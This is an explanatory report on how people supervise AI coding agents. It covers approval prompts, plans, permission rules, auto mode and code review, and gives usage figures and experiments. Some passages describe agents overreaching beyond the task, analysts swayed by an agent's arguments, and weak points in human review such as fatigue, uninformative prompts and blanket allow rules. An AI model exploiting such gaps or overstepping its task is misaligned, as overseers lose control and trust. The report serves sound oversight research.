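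She could approve each action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode that asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The script can't delete any orders until she answers. But the prompt for the reset may show only "python3 reset.py", which looks the same whichever database the script will delete. She would have just approved two harmless edits and a test, and to catch the mistake she would have to open the script and then the settings file.

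She could instead have the agent list its steps, then correct and approve them before work starts. If the plan would remove the delivery charge from overseas orders, this is the easiest time to object, because no code exists yet. But she won't find the faulty setting this way, because the plan will only list resetting the test database, which is the correct step.

The user can also set permissions in advance. She might let the agent edit the checkout files and run any Python script, but forbid it to touch the shared code. The reset would then run without her approval because it is a Python script. If she had allowed only the test command, the agent would have had to ask before running it. These rules apply even while she is at lunch, but she has to foresee which actions could do harm.

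Finally, she could watch the agent work and interrupt it if something looks wrong. If it starts editing the wrong file, she can stop it and lose only a minute's work. But interrupting is useless if it deletes the database, because that takes two seconds.

Users can combine these methods, for example by approving a plan and then watching the agent work. Claude Code has an auto mode, a form of selective review in which a second AI model checks actions and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default.

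### Anthropic's figures on approval and interruption

Anthropic has published detailed figures on how people supervise Claude Code. Anthropic sells Claude Code and measured all the figures itself. They come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (all 2026). In the table, a "turn" is the agent's work between a user message and when the agent next stops.

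| Behaviour | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users approve a permission prompt | 93% (March 2026), 97% (August 2026) | Users' answers to prompts in Claude Code |
| Users reject a plan | 39% | Users' answers to plans in Claude Code |
| Users approve everything automatically | About 20% of sessions for people with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions | Logs of people who joined after 19 September 2025 |
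| Users interrupt the agent | 5% of turns after about ten sessions, about 9% for experienced users | The same logs |
| Users make the planning decisions | About 70% of decisions | An AI model's reading of about 400,000 sessions |
| Users make the decisions on how to carry out the plan | About 20% of decisions | The same reading |

Users object to plans far more often than to single actions. This fits the last two rows, where users mostly decide what to build and leave the agent to decide how. But a user may reject a plan just to add a detail, so the 39% does not mean that two plans in five were bad.

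The 97% counts only prompts that appeared, and many users have arranged to see fewer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python script, like the one in the shop example. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

Experienced users use automatic approval more often than new users, and they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. It also notes that manual approval was the default, so some people may have taken time to choose the setting they preferred. The experienced group excludes everyone who gave up on the agent early, who may have trusted it least.

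It isn't clear whether experienced users step in more or less often overall, because the comparison depends on how many prompts each turn brings. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns. A user who rejected 3% of prompts at random would reject at least one in about 26% of turns if each turn brought ten prompts, and in about 9% if each brought three.

Users also often interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to catching mistakes. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users had enough help to continue on their own.

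### Experiments on catching harmful actions

Experimenters can plant bad actions and count how many of them users let through, which usage figures don't show. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent: approving each action, using an automatic mode and writing one's own permission policy. Some of the agent's actions overreached, meaning they went beyond what the task required.

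Policies gave the weakest protection. Among the first 94 eligible participants, they blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did, and 19 points less than the automatic mode. Only 16 of these participants wrote a policy, so the first difference is uncertain and could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. The main analysis, which added more people to the policy group, gave similar results.

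Even when checking every action, participants approved 40% of the overreaching actions that they were prompted about. They approved 46% in the automatic mode and 67% when they had written a policy. The rate with a policy may be higher because the policy already blocks the actions people mind most, rather than because writing it made them careless. For example, someone whose policy blocks deletions never sees a prompt about one, and the prompts she does see may concern actions she minds less.

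Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, telling them only that it was a coding study. Once per session, it replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the gap. People who checked every action in the first experiment saw seven overreaching actions, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous one among many routine prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they would lose nothing if a folder was deleted. They might have been more careful with their own code.

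Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, but part of the drop may come from differences between testers, since people who click fastest also get through the most prompts. The comparison with auto mode is incomplete because Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and auto mode each blocked, and a system that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

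Uninformative prompts may partly explain why user review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 cases, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, typically because it showed a command without its effect on their files. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often prompts prevent failures.

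A prompt about one action can also hide the combined effect of several. An agent might be allowed to read a customer list and send emails, but not to email the list to an outsider. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a screen that links each request to earlier actions and shows their combined consequence. It compares this screen with a chronological log of the same facts, so any difference in approvals should come from how the screen presents them. The 80 volunteers judge both unsafe and legitimate requests, which can show whether a screen helps people tell them apart or just makes them refuse more. With 20 people per design, the experiment can detect only fairly large effects.

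### Code review when AI increases the volume

Developers also supervise agents by reviewing their finished code. A programmer submits changes as a pull request, and colleagues can comment on it before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with AI. The data run from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

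The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

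For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 at the end. People commented on roughly 65 of these, up from 39, so they did more substantive reviewing even though they commented on a smaller share. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

Reviewers do not seem to have scrutinized code less because it came from AI. He et al. compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same person in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, the AI-authored ones received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. They were no less likely to get a human review. The lack of review seems to come from the total volume, and partly from the firm's decision to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

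The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-authored code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures miss slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, and fewer people were looking for problems. The study also has no comparison company, so it can't show how much review would have changed without AI.

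Human attention also limits agents at Anthropic. Inc. Russia reports that in Anthropic's study of its own staff, agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to reply.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI developers' open-source code and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. But the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found much less review in its open-source sample, where most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review.

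Individual reviewers may also become more lenient toward agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rate for agents' pull requests rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their experience with agents. The agents' requests did not get smaller, and general leniency is an unlikely explanation because approval of human-written requests fell over the same period. But reviewers may have learned which tasks agents do well and assigned them only those, which would justify the higher approval rate.

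### Whether high approval means good work, justified trust or inattention

Three invented developers show why an approval rate can't settle this. Each sees 1,000 permission prompts and rejects 30, so each approves 97%.

| Developer | Harmful actions proposed | Harmful actions rejected | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Has checked the agent's record and now skims | 1 | 0 | 1 |
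| Clicks without reading | 30 | 1 | 29 |

One developer reads the prompts carefully and approves 970 of the 1,000 actions because they are fine. Another skims the prompts, rejects 30 actions as a matter of taste, and misses the one harmful action. If that action is minor and easy to undo, her trust in the agent is justified, because reading 1,000 prompts to catch it would waste her time. The third developer does not supervise the agent at all.

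To distinguish users who trust an agent because of its record from those who approve its actions without reading, researchers need to know which actions were harmful, ideally from experts who judge them without seeing the user's answer. They can then plant prompts for harmful actions and count how many each person catches. Response times help a little. Someone who approves a ten-line command in half a second hasn't read it, but someone who takes a minute may have been doing something else. Researchers could also make the agent less reliable for a while. A user whose trust depends on the agent's record should begin rejecting more actions, while one who clicks without reading would carry on as before.

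Nearly all of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which is some evidence of inattention. This doesn't show how much of the 97% approval rate in ordinary use is due to inattention, because most real prompts probably concern safe actions.

Researchers can also randomise what the agent recommends, which separates reliance on the agent from simple agreement with it. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that Anthropic did this with 50 analysts who used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four choices of method, the researchers told the agent to argue for one of two reasonable options, picked at random. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if it had no influence. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued against a preference they had already stated,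 and in 6% when it agreed with them.

This is strong evidence that the analysts relied on the agent, but not that they were careless, because both options were defensible and the agent gave reasons. The agent had a weaker effect on their final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% otherwise. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.069), even though the researchers used a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach.

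Of those who answered a closing questionnaire, 52% thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. This casts some doubt on the estimate that users make 70% of planning decisions. A developer who adopts the agent's argument and repeats it as an instruction may be counted as having made a decision that the agent largely shaped.

### Why usage logs cannot show the effect of control

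Users choose how closely to supervise an agent based on the task. A developer might approve every action when she works on a payment system but let the agent run freely on a hobby project. The logs could then show more serious accidents with approval than without it, even if approval prevents many accidents.

In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions, the tasks differed between manual approval and auto mode. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The flagging could also produce such a gap, even if the modes were equally safe. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and 63 in each mode contained such an action. If the system flagged all of these sessions, and flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto sessions in total,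 the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

The same caution applies to productivity. Anthropic reports that auto-mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. But He et al. found that early adopters of AI tools were already far more productive than their colleagues before adopting them. Comparing each person's output before and after a change of mode removes lasting differences between people, but it doesn't correct for someone switching to auto mode because they had just received a large batch of easy work.

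A company could avoid these problems by randomly assigning each new user a default mode and comparing users by the default they received, even if they later changed it. Experts would also judge a random sample of sessions, regardless of whether the safety system had flagged them. Anthropic's August change came fairly close to this, since it moved individual and Team plans to auto mode while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. But large firms differ from individual subscribers, and their work may have changed for other reasons that month. Anthropic could have measured the effect of replacing approval prompts by switching customers over in a random order and comparing those already on auto mode with those still waiting.
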